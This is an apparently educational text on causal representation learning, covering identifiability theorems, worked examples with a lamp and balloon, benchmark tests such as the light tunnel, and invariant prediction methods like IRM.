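*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes what these cases have in common. A transformation of the latent variables is undetectable if the model allows both the transformed latent distribution and a mixing function that undoes the transformation. In the lamp example, rotation leaves the standard Gaussian unchanged, and g can be any function, including one that reverses the rotation. Researchers can remove the ambiguity by restricting g or by collecting data from several environments, in which the latent distribution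 changes in ways that a rotated model cannot match.

### An experiment with 12,000 models

Before these results became widely known in machine learning, many researchers hoped that neural networks would find the right variables. They mostly used variational autoencoders, which compress each image to a few numbers and then try to reconstruct the image from them. Variants added a penalty meant to make the numbers statistically independent. Researchers hoped the representation would be disentangled, meaning that each number would track one factor, such as an object's size or color.

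Locatello and colleagues tested six of these variants on seven datasets of simple images, including flat shapes and 3D models of cars, for which they knew the true factors. They used the same network design throughout and trained each variant on each dataset with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 combinations. They scored the results on six measures of disentanglement.

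The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Because of the seed, a run with a bad setting often scored higher than a run with a good one. Researchers could not identify the good runs without knowing the true factors, because quantities that can be computed without labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably pick out the disentangled models.

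The researchers also checked whether settings that worked in one case would work in another. They chose the best setting for one seed, dataset and measure, trained a model with that setting and a new seed, and compared it with a randomly chosen model. The table gives the share of trials in which the model with the chosen setting did at least as well as the randomly chosen one.

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
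|---|---|---|
| Same measure | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different measure | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Tossing a coin would give about 50%. The only good result required knowing the dataset's true factors, and someone who knows those factors has little need for an unsupervised method.

Classifiers did not reliably learn from fewer examples when they used representations with higher disentanglement scores, either. Locatello and colleagues interpret this result cautiously because few of their models were well disentangled. An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another.

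The six methods are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiment tested a reasonable objection to the theorem, that real images might have structure that happens to match a network's built-in biases. For these methods, the match was too poor to rely on, even with very simple images.

### Independent mechanisms and sparse changes

The penalties in that experiment also favored statistically independent variables, which was a mistake. Causal variables are often dependent, because some of them cause others. Schölkopf and colleagues mention forks and knives, which tend to appear in the same pictures although we would want to represent them as separate objects. A method that requires statistical independence cannot do this.

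Schölkopf and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the experiment, suggest two principles to use instead. Under the principle of independent causal mechanisms, changing one mechanism in a system does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. Their example is how we see objects. A chair's shape does not depend on where we stand, so when we walk around it, only the viewpoint changes, and we can work out the shape from the changing image. The principle fails when we happen to stand exactly where two unconnected edges line up, as in some optical illusions.

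The other principle is their conjecture that small shifts usually change only a few mechanisms, which they call the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. Suppose a finger is holding up a cube. If the finger moves, the cube falls, and many pixels change. In a causal model of the scene, only the mechanism for the finger's position has changed, because the cube still obeys the same law. A learner could therefore look for variables whose mechanisms mostly stay the same across datasets.

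This is enough to choose between the two sets of variables in the lamp example. Suppose somebody takes a second set of photographs after installing a lamp whose brightness varies twice as much, so that the variance of z₁ rises from 1 to 4. Only one mechanism has changed if the variables are brightness and height. If they are the rotated variables w₁ and w₂, both mechanisms must have changed, because both variances have risen to 2.5 and a correlation of −0.6 has appeared. A learner that prefers sparse changes will therefore reject w₁ and w₂.

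She still can't reject the description v₁ = z₁ and v₂ = z₁ + z₂. The new lamp changes the mechanism of v₁, but v₂ still equals v₁ plus the same noise, so this description is as sparse as the true one. More changes of the right kinds can rule it out, and the positive theorems on causal representation learning specify those kinds.

Both principles are assumptions, and both are sometimes false. The thermostat and the compensating gene violate independence of mechanisms because each is tuned to offset something else. In the exercise example, anyone who knew that the two effects cancel could calculate one from the other. Sparse shifts are plausible when somebody replaces a lamp, but less so when a diagnostic system moves to a new hospital, where the patients, the doctors' habits and the scanners may all differ. A new scanner is especially problematic because it changes the mixing function. The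 sparse-shift hypothesis covers only small changes, and even for those it is hard to test in advance, since whether a change is sparse depends on the variables used to describe it.

### Grades of recovery

No method recovers latent variables exactly, because renumbering the variables or changing their units doesn't change the observations. Theorems therefore guarantee recovery only up to some set of transformations, and four such sets are common. In the table, ẑ stands for the learned variables and π for an unknown reordering.

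| Recovery up to | Relation to the true variables | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Order and scale | ẑⱼ = cⱼ · z_π(j) | Changing one variable at a time, and comparing the sizes of changes |
| Order and a separate invertible function for each variable | ẑⱼ = ψⱼ(z_π(j)) | Changing one variable at a time, on an unknown and possibly distorted scale |
| Blocks | Each learned block is an invertible function of one true block | Reading or replacing a whole group of variables |
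| A linear map | ẑ = Az + b | Training linear classifiers, given labels |

Recovery up to order and scale is the strongest grade in the table, but it is usually unattainable when the mixing is nonlinear, because g can absorb any stretching of a variable's scale. The next grade is still very useful because, as *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) explains, a user with a few labelled examples can match the learned variables to human concepts and then fit a separate regression for each one.

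To illustrate block recovery, suppose the balloon also moves from side to side. A method might recover brightness as one block and the balloon's position as another. The second block would contain two numbers that together determine the position, but neither has to be the height. A user could copy the balloon's position from one photograph to another without affecting the lamp, but could not use the model to raise the balloon straight up. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) similarly points out that a method may recover everything about an object such as a red block as a single vector, without separating named attributes such as color.

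*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) proves which transformations of learned coordinates preserve the causal meaning of high-level concepts when each concept is computed from one block of coordinates. Invertible changes within blocks preserve it, as does reordering the coordinates if one keeps track of which block belongs to which concept. Every other transformation destroys the causal meaning of at least one such set of concepts.

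Recovery up to a linear map does not rule out the 45-degree rotation, which is a linear map, but it is good enough for some purposes. If a straight boundary separates photographs of bright lamps from the rest in the true variables, a straight boundary also separates them in the learned variables, and labelled examples can be used to find it.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) matches tasks in AI interpretability to grades. It suggests that a linear map is enough for sorting inputs into two classes. Steering, which pushes a network's internal activity towards some concept, may need only blocks of variables, while editing a single piece of the network's knowledge needs individual variables. These are proposals, and the paper leaves open which grade is the weakest that works in practice. If they are right, successful steering is little evidence that researchers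 have found individual causal variables.

### Is there one right set of variables?

Brightness and height have so far counted as the true variables, but which variables are more natural can depend on which interventions are possible. Suppose the lamp and the motor that lifts the balloon share a power supply, and the only control in the room is a knob that raises or lowers both by equal amounts. Turning the knob changes w₁ and leaves w₂ alone. For someone who can only turn the knob, w₁ and w₂ are the more natural variables, and a learner who compared photographs taken at different settings and preferred sparse changes would choose them. Unscrewing the bulb, however, changes only brightness in the original description, but both w₁ and w₂ in the rotated one. Schölkopf and colleagues accordingly argue that a causal model is not fully specified until the possible interventions are.

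Variables can also differ in their level of detail. In an election with 100 voters, one can describe every ballot or only each candidate's total. Both descriptions support interventions. If a campaign wins over ten voters, its candidate's total rises by ten, and the effect on the result is the same whichever ten they were. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) arranges such descriptions in a hierarchy in which larger units are made up of smaller ones, and requires a proper abstraction to preserve causal properties from one level to the next.

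*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) examines when it is safe to merge several low-level values into one high-level value. The usual condition is that the merged values all have the same high-level effects. Vote totals meet this condition if only the election result matters, but not if the winner later rewards the districts that supported her, because the same total could then lead to different rewards. Total cholesterol doesn't meet it because it merges two quantities with different effects on the heart.

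The same data can therefore have several correct sets of causal variables, as well as many incorrect ones. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, calls causal representation learning ill-posed unless somebody specifies the level of abstraction, and it reports no obvious way for practitioners to choose a reasonable level, let alone automate the choice. A finer level supports more interventions, but it is not always safer, because it has more variables to recover and a method needs enough variation in the data to tell them all apart. If everyone in a district always voted the same way, no number of past elections would reveal the effect of changing one person's vote.

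## Conditions for recovering causal variables, and tests on a physical system

How much variation a method needs depends mainly on the mixing function and on what changes between datasets. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the simplest case, in which the latent variables follow linear equations and every measurement is a weighted sum of them. Data from the undisturbed system and one intervention on each latent variable are enough to recover the variables and their graph. In the worst case, that many interventions are necessary.

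### Two latent variables, step by step

Suppose the lamp in the photographed room is hot, so the air warms and the balloon rises when the lamp is bright:

z₁ = ε₁

z₂ = z₁ + ε₂

Here z₁ is brightness, z₂ is height, and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. To keep the mixing linear, we replace the camera with two sensors that record x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ + 2z₂. The learner has the readings but doesn't know the weights in these sums. Knowing them would be enough to compute z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁.

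She can compute the covariance matrix of the readings and its inverse. The inverse is useful because it adds up the mechanisms. Its entries are the coefficients of the sum of the squared noise terms, each scaled to variance 1 and written in terms of the readings. In the undisturbed room, this sum is

(2x₁ − x₂)² + (2x₂ − 3x₁)² = 13x₁² − 16x₁x₂ + 5x₂²

The learner knows only the right-hand side. Many other pairs of squares add up to the same total, which is the rotation problem again.

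Now somebody installs a lamp whose brightness varies half as much. The scaled noise term is then 2z₁, so the first square counts four times, and the total becomes 25x₁² − 28x₁x₂ + 8x₂². The learner subtracts the old total from the new one and gets

12x₁² − 12x₁x₂ + 3x₂² = 3(2x₁ − x₂)²

This is a multiple of a single square, which means the inverse covariance has changed by a rank-one matrix. The squared expression is 2x₁ − x₂, so the learner has found brightness.

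In a third dataset, a motor sets the balloon's height at random with variance 1, independently of the lamp's brightness. This is a hard intervention because it removes the lamp's effect on the height, even though the height still varies. The total is now (2x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₁)², or 5x₁² − 6x₁x₂ + 2x₂². It differs from the undisturbed total by −8x₁² + 10x₁x₂ − 3x₂². This change is not a multiple of a single square. It has rank two because the old mechanism for height involved brightness and the new one does not. The learner can therefore infer that the target of this intervention has a cause, while the target of the first has none.

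She can now remove the variable she has found from the totals. In the undisturbed room, 2x₁ − x₂ has variance 1, so its square enters the total exactly once, and the motor didn't affect it. Subtracting that square from the third total leaves (x₂ − x₁)², which gives her the height. Subtracting it from the undisturbed total leaves (2x₂ − 3x₁)², and 2x₂ − 3x₁ is height minus brightness. This must be the noise in the balloon's mechanism, so height equals brightness plus noise. She has recovered both variables and the arrow between them, but not their units or which direction counts as up.

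The same procedure works for any number of latent variables. An intervention changes one mechanism, so it replaces one square with another and the change has rank at most two. The change has rank one when the target has no causes, so the learner first finds an environment where this happens. After she removes that variable's direction, the change in some other environment drops to rank one, and the target in that environment has no causes except the one she has already found. She continues until no variables are left. She doesn't need to know the targets in advance, or the number of latent variables, which equals the rank of the inverse covariance matrix.

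### Why one intervention per variable

Suppose the learner has the data from the new lamp, but nobody touched the balloon. The square (2x₂ − 3x₁)² then appears unchanged in both datasets, so she can treat 2x₂ − 3x₁ as the second latent variable. This variable is height minus brightness. It is independent of brightness, so her graph has no arrow. Her model fits both datasets perfectly, but it is wrong about the effect of the lamp on the balloon. Squires and colleagues prove that the same can happen with any number d of latent variables if there are fewer than d interventions. When investigators measure the variables directly, the worst case requires only d − 1 interventions, because they only have to find the arrows.

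The result is less bad if the missing intervention is the one on the lamp, because the learner can still tell from the motor's rank-two change that the balloon has a cause. But preliminary calculations by Squires and colleagues suggest that the learner can't determine the variables themselves.

Soft interventions reveal less than hard ones. Suppose the motor holds the balloon loosely, so that its height still responds to the lamp, but only half as much. The new square then contains z₂ − ½z₁. The learner can't tell whether the second variable is z₂ and the intervention was soft, or the second variable is z₂ − ½z₁ and the intervention was hard. With more variables, soft interventions on each one reveal which variables are upstream of which, but not which arrows are direct. Hard interventions also rule out the description v₁ = z₁ and v₂ = z₁ + z₂, which a new lamp alone could not do. When the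 motor sets the height regardless of the lamp, z₂ becomes independent of z₁, while z₁ + z₂ still depends on it.

Squires and colleagues tested the procedure on 500 random models with five latent variables and ten measurements. The errors shrank as the sample grew from 2,500 to 250,000. They then built a more realistic simulation from measurements of lung cancer cells with different mutations. Its effects were weaker, so they used between one million and 100 million samples, compared with 90,000 cells in the real dataset.

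### When the mixing is nonlinear

A camera doesn't produce weighted sums, but the same camera takes the photographs in every environment, so its effect on the latent variables cancels out when we compare how often a given photograph appears in two environments. For example, suppose brightness has a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 0 under one lamp and 1 under another. For a photograph with brightness z₁, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is z₁ − ½. A classifier trained to tell which lamp a photograph came from estimates this quantity, so its output gives the brightness for any invertible camera.

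This is easy for the lamp because it has no causes. If the learner compares the undisturbed room with photographs in which a motor sets the balloon's height, the ratio depends on both height and brightness, because brightness influences height in the undisturbed room. But if she compares two different settings of the motor, the lamp doesn't influence the height in either dataset, so the ratio depends on height alone.

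In 2023, Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues proved a theorem for data of this kind under which each latent variable can be recovered up to order and a separate invertible function. The mixing function can be any smooth invertible function. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) lists the theorem's requirements. Each latent variable must undergo two hard interventions that are sufficiently different from each other, and the learner must know which datasets form a pair and how many latent variables there are. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves that for single-target interventions, knowing which datasets share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets, apart from the variables' names. An investigator who has yet to discover the variables will often not know which datasets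 share a target.

Two other results from 2023 need only one intervention per variable but restrict the model more. Simon Buchholz and colleagues allow nonlinear mixing but assume that the latent variables follow linear equations with Gaussian noise. The logarithm of the density ratio is then a quadratic expression in the latent variables, much as in the sensor example. Kartik Ahuja and colleagues do not make this assumption about the latent variables but restrict the mixing to polynomials, which leaves only a linear map undetermined. They use interventions that fix one variable at a constant. When brightness is constant, the only linear combination of brightness and height that stays constant is brightness itself, up to scale and a shift.

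### Sparse measurements, several views and sequences

Some methods need no interventions. Observational data can determine the whole latent graph if each latent variable has two measurements that depend on no other latent variable, and the equations are linear with non-Gaussian noise. A questionnaire might meet the measurement condition if two questions concerned only income and two others only health. A photograph doesn't meet it, because most pixels depend on several latent variables.

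Multi-view methods use two or more simultaneous recordings of the same scene. Suppose a camera records both the lamp and the balloon, while a light meter responds only to the lamp. One network processes the photographs and another the meter readings, and training pushes their outputs to match each other while varying as much as possible from one scene to another. Only the lamp's brightness affects both recordings, so the outputs can match only by encoding brightness. If two cameras both record the lamp and the balloon, brightness and the balloon's height affect both recordings, so the method recovers the two variables only as a block, without separating them. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, describe a recent method of this kind by Dingling Yao and colleagues, which allows almost any smooth distribution of the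 latent variables.

A related approach requires pairs of observations of the same case before and after an intervention, with all the noise terms unchanged. Such counterfactual data are hard to obtain. Squires and colleagues consider unpaired data more realistic in biology, where researchers compare different cells under different treatments.

Temporal methods learn from sequences such as films. CITRIS, by Phillip Lippe and colleagues, assumes that each variable depends on the previous frame but not on other variables in the same frame, and that the learner knows which variables someone intervened on at each step. In a film of a lamp and a balloon, for example, if someone resets the lamp, its brightness no longer follows from the previous frame, but the balloon's movement still does. The learner can therefore look for the part of its representation that becomes unpredictable exactly when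 someone intervenes on the lamp.

The table compares these results.

| Result | Data | Main assumptions | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | One hard intervention per latent variable, and undisturbed data | Linear mechanisms and mixing | Variables up to order and scale, and the graph |
| Ahuja and colleagues | One intervention per latent variable that fixes it at a constant | Polynomial mixing | Variables and graph |
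| Buchholz and colleagues | One intervention per latent variable, and undisturbed data | Linear mechanisms with Gaussian noise; noise-free, nonlinear mixing | Variables and graph |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Two hard interventions per latent variable, in known pairs | Smooth invertible mixing | Variables up to order and a separate invertible function for each |
| Yao and colleagues | Two or more views of each scene | Each view is a smooth invertible function of the variables behind it | The variables that the views share, as a block |
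| CITRIS | A sequence, with a record of which variables someone intervened on at each step | Effects take at least one time step | Variables, each of which may have several dimensions |

### Fewer environments than variables

One intervention per variable is a lot if there are hundreds of latent variables. When investigators can measure the variables, they can target many at once, which reduces the number of experiments needed to roughly the logarithm of the number of variables. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove in *Beyond identifiability* that the same reduction is possible for latent variables, even if the learner doesn't know the targets. They assume that the mechanisms and the mixing are linear, that measurement adds no noise, and that each intervention holds its targets constant.

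Suppose there are six latent variables and four interventional environments. Each environment holds three variables constant, each variable is constant in two environments, and no two variables are constant in the same pair. In any one environment, the measurements can vary along only three directions, one for each free variable. The variable that is constant in environments 1 and 2 is the only one that is free in both 3 and 4. The measurements from environments 3 and 4 therefore have exactly one direction of variation in common, which shows how that variable affects the measurements. The other five pairs of environments reveal the other five variables in the same way.

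The learner can work out the targets by counting the directions that a set of environments share, because this number equals the number of variables that are free in all of them. In general, the method requires that for every ordered pair of variables, some environment targets the first but not the second. With 1,000 latent variables, 13 well-chosen environments are enough, compared with 1,000 if each intervention has a single target.

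To find the graph, the learner also needs undisturbed data under two noise settings. The variance of each noise term must change by a different factor between the two settings. The noise terms are then the only combinations of the latent variables that are uncorrelated in both settings, so the learner can find them and read the equations from them.

Most theorems in this field assume unlimited data, but Lee and colleagues also give bounds for finite samples. With n samples and p measurements, the average error in the mixing weights is at most proportional to

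√(r · log(pn) / n)

where r is the largest number of variables that any environment leaves free. To halve this bound, an investigator needs roughly four times as many samples. An earlier bound for single-target interventions shrank only with the fourth root of n, so halving it took 16 times as many. The method finds the correct graph with high probability if the weakest arrow is stronger than a threshold proportional to d · √(log(pn)/n). Doubling the number of latent variables therefore roughly quadruples the data required.

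Unlike PC, the method doesn't assume faithfulness. But the bounds contain unspecified constants, so an investigator can't use them to calculate how many samples she needs. The method also assumes noise-free measurements, but real sensors add some variation along every direction, which makes it hard to count the directions that come from the latent variables.

The method in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) allows noisy linear measurements. It recovered latent variables more accurately than the alternatives on synthetic data and on simulations based on single-cell measurements. However, it requires the causal graph and the intervention targets as inputs, and assumes that the latent variables affect the measurements along directions at right angles to one another.

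### Soft interventions on unknown groups of variables

Many real changes of environment are soft interventions on several variables at once, and the targets are unknown. For this case, Ng and colleagues prove that the whole latent graph is identifiable under any smooth invertible mixing if the mechanisms are nonlinear with additive Gaussian noise and change in enough different ways.

Their proof depends on the variables that have no effects. Such a variable appears in the joint density only through its own Gaussian noise term, so the logarithm of the density is a quadratic function of it, with the same curvature everywhere. If a variable affects others through curved functions, the curvature usually varies. The learner uses this difference to find a variable without effects, works out its direct causes, and repeats the search among the remaining variables.

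The method needs many environments. The minimum is

3n + 3e + t − 2s + 1

where n is the number of latent variables and s is the number without effects. To get e and t, we ignore the directions of the arrows and join any two variables that have a common effect; e is then the number of edges, and t is the number of triangles. A chain of three variables needs 14 environments. If all pairs among ten variables are adjacent, the minimum is 284, compared with 20 for hard interventions in known pairs. Knowing less about each change means that the learner needs many more of them.

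This theorem also allows some blending. A learned variable may depend on the true one and on those of its direct causes that also directly cause all its effects. In the room with the hot lamp, the learner recovers brightness without blending, but her "height" may depend on both height and brightness. Changing the learned height while keeping the learned brightness fixed moves only the balloon, but changing the learned brightness while keeping the learned height fixed may move the balloon as well. Ng and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with three latent variables, and it recovered the correct graph in both cases.

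Acartürk and colleagues prove a weaker result under weaker assumptions. They show that a learner can recover, as a block, the group of all variables that at least one intervention targets. The interventions may be soft and unpaired, and each may have several unknown targets, but their effects must differ enough that together they cover the whole group. This requires at least as many environments as there are variables in the group. No variable outside the group may directly cause one inside it, and the learner must still know the total number of latent variables.

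### The light tunnel

Researchers usually test these methods on data simulated to fit the methods' assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge wanted a real system simple enough that any broadly useful method should work on it, and chose the light tunnel, one of the causal chambers. The tunnel is a long box with a colored light source at one end and a camera at the other. Two polarizers on rotating frames sit between them, and sensors measure the light at several points.

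The latent variables are the tunnel's five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, and the angles of the two polarizers. The researchers set these inputs, so they can impose any causal structure on the variables by using a computer to draw the values from a structural causal model.

Pixel intensity is roughly proportional to the brightness of the lights, except where the image is overexposed. The polarizers dim the light by an amount that depends on the angle between them. This dimming can't reveal the two polarizer angles separately, but reflections from the frames create a halo at the edge of the image that can. A network trained with the correct values of all five inputs reliably recovered them from new images, so the images contain the necessary information.

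The tunnel also has real noise, which simulations often lack. The light source flickers about 2,000 times a second, and the camera and sensors add their own errors. The strength of this noise depends on the polarizers, so it isn't simply added to a clean image.

To test whether such details matter, the researchers also built a noise-free simulator of the tunnel. A small neural network turns the same five inputs into images, and physical formulas are used to calculate the sensor readings. The researchers called the comparison a synthetic ablation.

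They tested one method from each of three families: the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, the multi-view method of Yao and colleagues, and CITRIS. The table below shows the scores for the contrastive method and CITRIS, averaged over five runs. The last two columns differ only in the images or readings used.

| Method and measure | Perfect score | Real tunnel | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
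| Contrastive: mean correlation between learned and true variables | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: edges to add, delete or reverse in the graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average R² between each learned variable and its own true variable | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: highest R² between a learned variable and a different true variable | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The data closely matched the contrastive method's assumptions about the latent variables. The five inputs followed linear equations with Gaussian noise, and each had one intervention, which shifted its mean. There were 60,000 images in total, 10,000 from each intervention and 10,000 from the undisturbed tunnel. The method did fairly well on the simulator, but on the real tunnel it didn't recover the inputs, and its graphs differed widely from run to run. The graphs averaged 7.6 errors, which is very poor with only ten pairs of variables.

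Gamella and colleagues conclude that the contrastive method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing, since the main difference between the simulator and the tunnel is that the simulator has no noise. They suggest that noise makes it harder to detect the interventions the method relies on. This is plausible, and adding realistic noise to the simulated images would test it directly.

The multi-view method used four views: the images, a group of light and current readings that depend only on the three colors, and one sensor for each of the two polarizer angles. It recovered the three colors fairly well from the images and the light readings, even though different colors can produce similar light readings, which violates one of the method's assumptions. It failed to recover a polarizer's angle from the images and a sensor that measures that angle almost perfectly, although this task looks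 easier. The network for the images didn't learn the angle, even though the network for the sensor did.

This failure can't be due to noise alone, because the method did no better on the simulator. A network with the same architecture could learn the angles from the images when it was trained with the correct angles as labels. Gamella and colleagues conjecture that the angles are hard to learn without labels because of how the images encode them, while the colors are easy because the red, green and blue channels are separate.

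CITRIS failed on the simulator as well. Its learned variables were more closely related to the wrong inputs than to the right ones. The researchers skipped a step that CITRIS's developers used to choose between trained models, because that step requires the true values of the latent variables. Skipping it may have lowered the scores, but a user with a new dataset wouldn't have those values either. The cause of the failure remains unclear.

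To test the methods fairly, Gamella and colleagues used the original code where possible, reproduced experiments from the original papers, tried many settings, and got help from the developers of the contrastive and multi-view methods. Details such as preprocessing and network design still affected the results drastically. For the multi-view method and CITRIS, they can't rule out that a different architecture or more data would have helped.

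They also acknowledge limits on what the benchmark can show. It tests assumptions about the mixing function, but not about the causal relations among the latent variables, because a computer generated those relations. Failure on such a simple test rig is more informative than success. The selection also favored methods with public code and included only one from each family, so other methods might do better. Still, the results are strong evidence that an identifiability theorem alone doesn't provide a working method. Gamella and colleagues argue that the theory is already quite advanced, and that turning it into reliable software deserves as much effort as relaxing its assumptions further.

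### Robot arms and opinion surveys

Later tests cover more complicated scenes, but mostly in simulation. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides about 200,000 images and three million video frames of simulated scenes, including robots and traffic. Users can change the causal structure and the available information to match or violate a method's assumptions. This makes it easier to see which assumption a method depends on, but the simulated images don't reproduce the noise of a physical camera.

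Acartürk and colleagues tried to recover the six joint angles of a simulated robot arm from images taken by two cameras. In their first experiment, the data met all the usual conditions, with a pair of hard interventions on each joint. The typical error was between 7 and 27 degrees, depending on the joint. RoboPEPP, a supervised method, was roughly as accurate when trained on about 6,500 poses with known angles. With labels for the whole dataset, its typical error was 2 to 6 degrees. The causal method used no labels in training, but the researchers used 1,000 separate samples with known angles to convert its outputs to the right scale.

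In a second experiment, the arm moved continuously in videos, each environment mainly moved one joint but disturbed the others, and the learned representation had more coordinates than the arm had joints. This setup violated even the weaker conditions of the block theorem. The researchers reserved some of the coordinates for the joints and penalized the network if the interventions affected the others. With 32 coordinates in total, the reserved ones explained 61% of the variation in the joint angles, compared with 23% without the penalty. The method therefore helped even when the theorem's conditions were not met, but it only had to gather information about the joints in the reserved coordinates, not separate one joint from another.

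*Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (Garg, Stettler and colleagues, 2026) applied causal representation learning to real opinion surveys. The measurements were survey answers, the environments were countries, and the model allowed countries to differ through soft interventions on several unknown variables. Because the data might fit several explanations, the method returns a probability distribution over models rather than a single model. From the World Values Survey, it inferred three latent variables that the researchers interpreted as economic hardship, demographics and cultural conservatism, with arrows from the first two to the third.

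These results agree with a widely accepted map of cultural differences, but nobody knows the true causal graph of people's values, so agreement with existing views is the main check available. For a stricter test, Garg and colleagues had a language model answer an American political survey and introduced their own interventions. The method recovered partisanship and opinions on four issues, including trade and immigration. The interventions were known, as in the light tunnel, but the answers came from a language model instead of people.

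## Whether causal features make predictions robust to change

Recovering causal variables is hard, so it matters what they are good for once an investigator has them. The benefit researchers mention most often is a predictor that stays accurate under a distribution shift. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- When conditions change, some mechanisms change and the rest stay the same.
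- A predictor that uses all of the target's direct causes, and nothing else, relies only on the target's own mechanism. Changes to other mechanisms therefore don't affect it.
- So causal predictors are safer than others under distribution shift.

The first premise combines independent mechanisms with sparse shifts, and it is more plausible when the change is a new lamp than when it is a new hospital. The other two steps need more care.

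### The price of relying on causes

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, consider a target with one cause and one effect. If we call the cause exposure, the target illness and the effect a symptom score, the equations are:

Exposure = N₁

Illness = exposure + N₂

Symptoms = illness + N₃

The noise terms N₁ and N₂ both have variance 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. N₃ always has variance 1.

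An analyst who predicts illness from exposure alone finds the same coefficient, 1, in both environments. If she uses both features, the best weights on exposure and symptoms are 1/11 and 10/11 in the first environment, and 1/21 and 20/21 in the second. If a faulty device then records every symptom score as a million, any linear predictor that gives weight to symptoms will be very inaccurate, while the exposure-only predictor does as well as before. If exposure and symptoms can change in any way, the exposure-only predictor is the only linear predictor whose worst-case error is finite.

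However, the causal predictor, which uses only exposure, is much less accurate under ordinary conditions. Its mean squared error is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. The predictor that uses both features has an error below 1 in each, which makes the causal predictor's error 11 to 21 times larger. In this example, the causal predictor is safer only in the worst case.

### When the target's mechanism is not stable

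The second premise assumes that the analyst has recorded every direct cause. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulated a target that depends on one recorded feature and on a hidden variable that also affects that feature. The hidden variable's average differs between environments. Within each environment the target rises with the feature, but a line fitted to the pooled data falls. Three methods designed for distribution shift also produced a falling slope.

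The mechanism that produces the target can also change. Smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) uses this example to explain why social scientists seldom expect causal relationships to hold everywhere.

In many tasks the target causes the features, as when a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. A predictor restricted to direct causes may then have no features to use. If only the frequency of the disease changes, the distribution of symptoms given the disease stays the same. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones. If 10% of people are sick, half of those with the symptom are sick. If 50% are sick, 90% of those with the symptom are sick. The doctor must therefore adjust the prediction for the new frequency, even though the symptom's mechanism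 is unchanged.

Alimisis and Diou (2025), in *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*, build on an invariance of this kind. Their network takes pictures from before and after an action and predicts which action caused the change. It subtracts one picture's representation from the other's. Training favors differences that have few nonzero entries and are similar for the same action on different objects, such as opening a door and opening a box. They report large gains over earlier methods on combinations of action and object missing from the training data, including in real kitchen scenes. The method needs labelled pairs of pictures, which most prediction tasks don't provide.

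### Colored digits

Arjovsky and colleagues also made a test from handwritten digits. They labeled high digits 1 and low digits 0, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so shape predicts the label 75% of the time. They then colored each digit according to its label. Color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. The causal order is shape → label → color.

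When color and shape predict different labels, a learner has to choose between them. In the first training environment, color is right and shape is wrong in 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.2 × 0.75 = 15%. In the second, the figures are 22.5% and 7.5%. The most accurate rule in training is therefore to follow color and ignore shape, which is 80% and 90% accurate in the two training environments but only 10% accurate in the test environment. A rule that follows shape is 75% accurate in all three.

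The shape rule is not the most accurate in any of the three environments. In the test environment, the best rule reverses the color rule and scores 90%. Shape is the right choice for someone who doesn't know how color will relate to the label, and it beats following color only when color is less than 75% reliable.

Results depend heavily on the training environments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that typical and worst-case accuracy remained far apart after adding an environment in which color agreed with the label 70% of the time, but came much closer when the added environment was one in which color usually disagreed with the label.

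### Searching for what stays the same

Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, tests every subset of the features. It keeps a subset if the target has the same distribution given those features in all training environments, and returns the features common to every subset it keeps. If the target's mechanism is stable across environments and the analyst has recorded all of the target's direct causes, the method keeps the set of direct causes, so every feature it returns is a direct cause.

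On the colored digits, color fails the test because it is 80% reliable in one environment and 90% in the other. Shape and color together also fail. Shape alone passes, but so does the empty set, because half of the labels are 1 in both environments. Shape and the empty set share no features, so the method returns nothing. If 60% of the digits in one environment were high, 55% of its labels would be 1, the empty set would fail, and the method would correctly return shape. The method can find a cause only if that cause changes between environments. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) notes that in practice the result is often empty or contains only a few of the causes.

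The method also needs meaningful features, which pixels are not, and 30 features have over a billion subsets. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to avoid both problems. It learns a representation Φ of the input and a classifier w that works on top of it:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w

subject to: for every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower Rₑ

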